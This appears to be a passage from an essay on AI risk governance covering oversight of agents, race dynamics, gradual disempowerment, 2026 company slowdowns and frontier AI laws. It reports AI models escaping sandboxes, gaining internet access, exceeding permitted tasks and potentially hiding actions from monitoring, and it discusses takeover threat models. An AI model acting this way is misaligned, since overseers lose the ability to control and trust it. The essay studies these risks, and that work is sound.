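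An engineer who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is in a similar position. She may deserve some blame, but if most people in her place would have done the same, punishing her won't prevent the next accident. Her employer decided how many agents to run, how many requests to send her and how long she had for each. Green similarly argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make a faulty system look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

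Green would therefore require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm for important decisions. A company that runs AI agents could meet a similar standard by planting dangerous actions among the agents' real ones and reporting what share its reviewers stopped at their normal working speed. Anthropic's trial shows that this is feasible, but the human reviewers' poor result supported a product that Anthropic wanted people to use. A company that relied on human reviewers to reassure its customers would have much less reason to test them.

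## Do the people in charge have the motive and the freedom to choose safety?

The people in charge of AI have a strong motive to choose safety because a catastrophe would kill or disempower them too. But competition limits their freedom to choose it, and some of them may want things that would be dangerous for everyone else. Good reviewers and sound engineering can't protect people if those who run a company or government decide not to use them.

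In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement the day it came out. They argued that the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who used them to gain power and wealth. They thought any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to be done first by a "rogue human" with AI's help. They also distrusted the industry leaders who had signed the statement, because those leaders had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position.

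Yet Lazar and colleagues also wrote that AI's future is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. These two views are hard to reconcile, because if a few people control AI and use it for their own ends, the public doesn't control it yet. They saw the difficulty, since they called for new institutions and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants godlike AI at all. They described what people could do together, without predicting that people would do it.

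Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in an essay on 30 November 2026. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), he wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. But he was arguing for new laws, so he evidently didn't expect every company to make those choices voluntarily.

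### If people are the real danger

Some critics go further and conclude that there is little need to study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, which can affect how people design, use or regulate a machine. These critics argue that AI threatens humanity only in combination with these limits, so reducing them would reduce the threat. Since people already have other reasons to reduce them, the critics conclude, research on rogue superintelligence would add little.

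Swoboda and colleagues doubt that harm always requires human frailty. Several research groups might each make a sensible advance without knowing about the others, and those advances might be dangerous in combination. A defender could fairly reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every harm can be traced back to some frailty, advice to "reduce human frailty" is no more useful than advice to "avoid mistakes".

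To make the advice useful, someone has to identify which frailties matter, and that may require studying the scenarios the critics want to set aside. For example, an engineer is more likely to take messages between agents seriously if she has already thought about what cooperating agents could do. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their limits well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

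The argument identifies a real source of danger, and better training, regulation and management would prevent many accidents. But attributing the risk to the makers instead of the machine doesn't reduce it. If AI is dangerous because of human weakness, we can't consider it safe just because humans are in charge.

### Why developers race when they would rather slow down

Developers may all prefer a slower pace and still speed up. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. If both slow down or both race, they split it evenly, but if only one races, it takes 90. Each company that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the average result for each company, with A's first.

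| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| **A races** | 81, 9 | 40, 40 |

If B slows down, A gets 81 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 9 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

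In these figures, a catastrophe counts as lost business, but people who expect to die in one should think it much worse. Suppose A counts it as a loss of 400. Racing against a cautious B is then worth 41 to A on average (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400), less than the 50 A gets by slowing down. If B races, slowing down is also better for A, because it is worth −31 and racing is worth −40.

That restraint can disappear if A thinks its rival has already created most of the danger. Suppose a second racer raises the risk only from 10% to 11%. If B races, A gets about 0.5 by racing too and −31 by holding back. A would still hold back if it knew B would, but it won't do so alone.

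In this last case, the companies mainly need a way to trust each other, so inspectors who could confirm that both had slowed down might be enough. If the companies care mostly about the market, or think the risk is small, inspection won't be enough, and someone will have to penalise the company that races.

OpenAI describes its own position in much the same way as the last case. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that a laboratory that slows down alone can't know whether the others are slowing down too. A company benefits from blaming its haste on rivals, but the problem would exist even if OpenAI were exaggerating.

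Companies could agree to slow down together, but that could be illegal, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may be forming a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be lawful. A law requiring everyone to slow down would avoid this problem.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Even people who are free to act may not know what to change until it is hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can alter it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and altering it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought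 the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could have shown the commission how cars would later reshape cities.

The dilemma helps explain why both sides of the dispute over abstract scenarios have a point. A government that restricts AI today may pick the wrong problem, as the commission did. But if it waits for the evidence, hospitals, banks and armies may already depend on the systems it wants to change.

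Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. Developers could also pause between finishing a model and relying on it. Lotz reports that Amodei announced Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The pause comes at the right time, because nothing depends on a newly trained model yet. But Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do has been doubling every four months, and 14 days is only about a ninth of that time.

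### Handing over one decision at a time

People could also lose control without anyone choosing to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved steadily and no system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people to do the work, and they think this second reason matters more. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their labour. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

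Suppose a company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system does it faster and better. A rival that has a person check every choice loses business, so it soon lets an AI system choose too. Investors prefer companies that need fewer people, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state that raises its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens, and the companies that pay those taxes can spend money to change policy and public opinion. Each decision is reasonable for whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses may lose out to someone who doesn't.

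The economy might boom throughout. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Both could happen even if every system were successfully trained to do what its developer intends.

People have always delegated decisions, so delegation alone isn't a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets software run its traffic lights meets neither condition if engineers can still change the software. It would be worse off if nobody on staff still knew how the lights worked.

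### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden turns, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

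This is a strong objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers need workers less each year. Resistance would so have its best chance early on, when fewer people would see a reason to resist.

The Alignment Forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies, so if AI systems earned no wages, the income from their work would go to human owners. Governments could tax any wages the systems did earn. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that presidents and chief executives would lose power: they are few enough to coordinate, they would badly want to stay in charge, and well-aligned AI advisers could warn them in time. It concludes that the convincing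 versions of the gradual disempowerment story either require misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Its author guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most AI systems will work for companies and government departments, whose interests can differ from those of every person in them. Shareholders may replace a chief executive who puts caution before profit. But the essay is right that a small group with a lot to lose would be easier to organise than a whole society.

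For most people, though, the essay's alternative isn't much better. If a few dozen people kept all the power permanently, everyone else's loss would still be an existential catastrophe.

The essay also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since a well-aligned AI system might govern better than selfish and badly informed people do. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees reportedly expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI, and disputes Axios' reporting on the subject. Handing power to an AI that seems good would be safe only if people were right about its goals, and they couldn't correct a mistake after a permanent handover.

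### Machines that obey the wrong person

The arguments so far depend on the people in charge wanting a good outcome, but some people don't. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could help a small group make biological or chemical weapons by giving it knowledge that once required experts. In one experiment they cite, researchers easily repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. A design is still far from a working weapon, but the system did what its users directed it to do.

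A government could abuse obedient AI on a larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials and always obeyed, a ruler would no longer have to worry about refusals.

When the danger comes from the person who controls an AI, better control makes it worse. Developers could train AI systems to refuse harmful orders, and to some extent they already do. But a system that refuses its owner's orders is no longer fully under that owner's direction, and somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse. Human direction can protect people from a misaligned AI, but it protects them from the person directing the AI only if other people can overrule that person.

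### What companies did in 2026

AI companies slowed down alone several times in 2026, though according to the race argument they will rarely do so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. That month Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got access to the internet, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

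In the same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed. In November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model until at least January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted this. The company has already moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 employees, and it will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

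These decisions lost the companies money and time, and they show that companies have more freedom than the simplest version of the race argument implies. But most of them followed an incident or a failed test, and the companies themselves decided when to start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

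A slowdown can also suit a company for other reasons. UA.News reports the journalist Reed Albergotti's point that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so a slower pace gives investors a clearer route to profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, so investors clearly didn't panic. The rise doesn't prove that they liked the delay, because a stockbroker recommended the shares and an important share index added the company on the same day. Smaller research projects also continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

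The strongest evidence for the race argument came in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company would do this if it was willing to slow down but unwilling to be the only one. November's delay shows that Anthropic may still choose to wait, though it is not obliged to.

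The American government has done little to change these incentives. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, also rejects a slowdown, which would reduce the company's orders.

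### What the law can compel

Some laws bind developers, but most require disclosure rather than restraint. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

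The California law can therefore make a company keep a promise it has put in its plan. But the company writes the plan, and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small for companies this large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, roughly 81,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on safety plans but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat offences can bring fines of up to $3 million. Faster reports would help other companies protect themselves, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

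The European Union has stronger powers. Separately from Article 14's rules on human oversight, its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it does least about dangerous systems still in development.

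Amodei's proposals for American law would cover that stage. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before they use a model internally, with independent assessors working inside the company. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block their training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas.

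None of this is law yet. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing, so Congress may become more willing to act. But an American law wouldn't bind a developer in another country, and the race between companies could continue as a race between states unless their governments agreed on limits and could check that everyone kept to them.

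### Whose direction counts?

Sara Hooker, who doubts that extinction is a credible risk, objects that a few large companies would set the pace and expect everyone else to accept it. She told NDTV that this would inevitably lead to unequal access to AI. She argues that a company can't say development must stop and then claim to be the only one responsible enough to continue.

Her objection applies well to OpenAI's plan. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising those limits as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Yet the laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves. According to Diario TI, the plan gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what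 would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The suggested measure of capability, perplexity, has similar problems. It shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's because they come from its private code. If the limits are meant to keep humanity in control, people outside the industry need a way to set and check them.

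Amodei would leave those decisions to the law, which is a better answer to Hooker, but companies can shape laws too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, and lose influence once the public takes an interest, as it now has with AI. Who is right could depend on the details of the rules. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold, and a low one could burden small companies and developers of open models.

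Hooker also calls a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement", because people already use capable models and can use them for good or bad purposes. Her argument holds for the harms she worries about most, such as misinformation, but it doesn't address Jacob Coxon's fear, which was about models that don't exist yet.

Making a slowdown work conflicts with sharing power over AI. A few companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds, and inspectors can watch them more closely, but those companies then have more power over everyone else. If many developers can build frontier models, no single group controls AI, but any one developer can break an agreement to slow down. A public regulator could let a small number of companies build the most advanced systems while citizens kept the power to change the rules. Only citizens of the country that made the law would have that power, though a catastrophe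 would also affect people in other countries.
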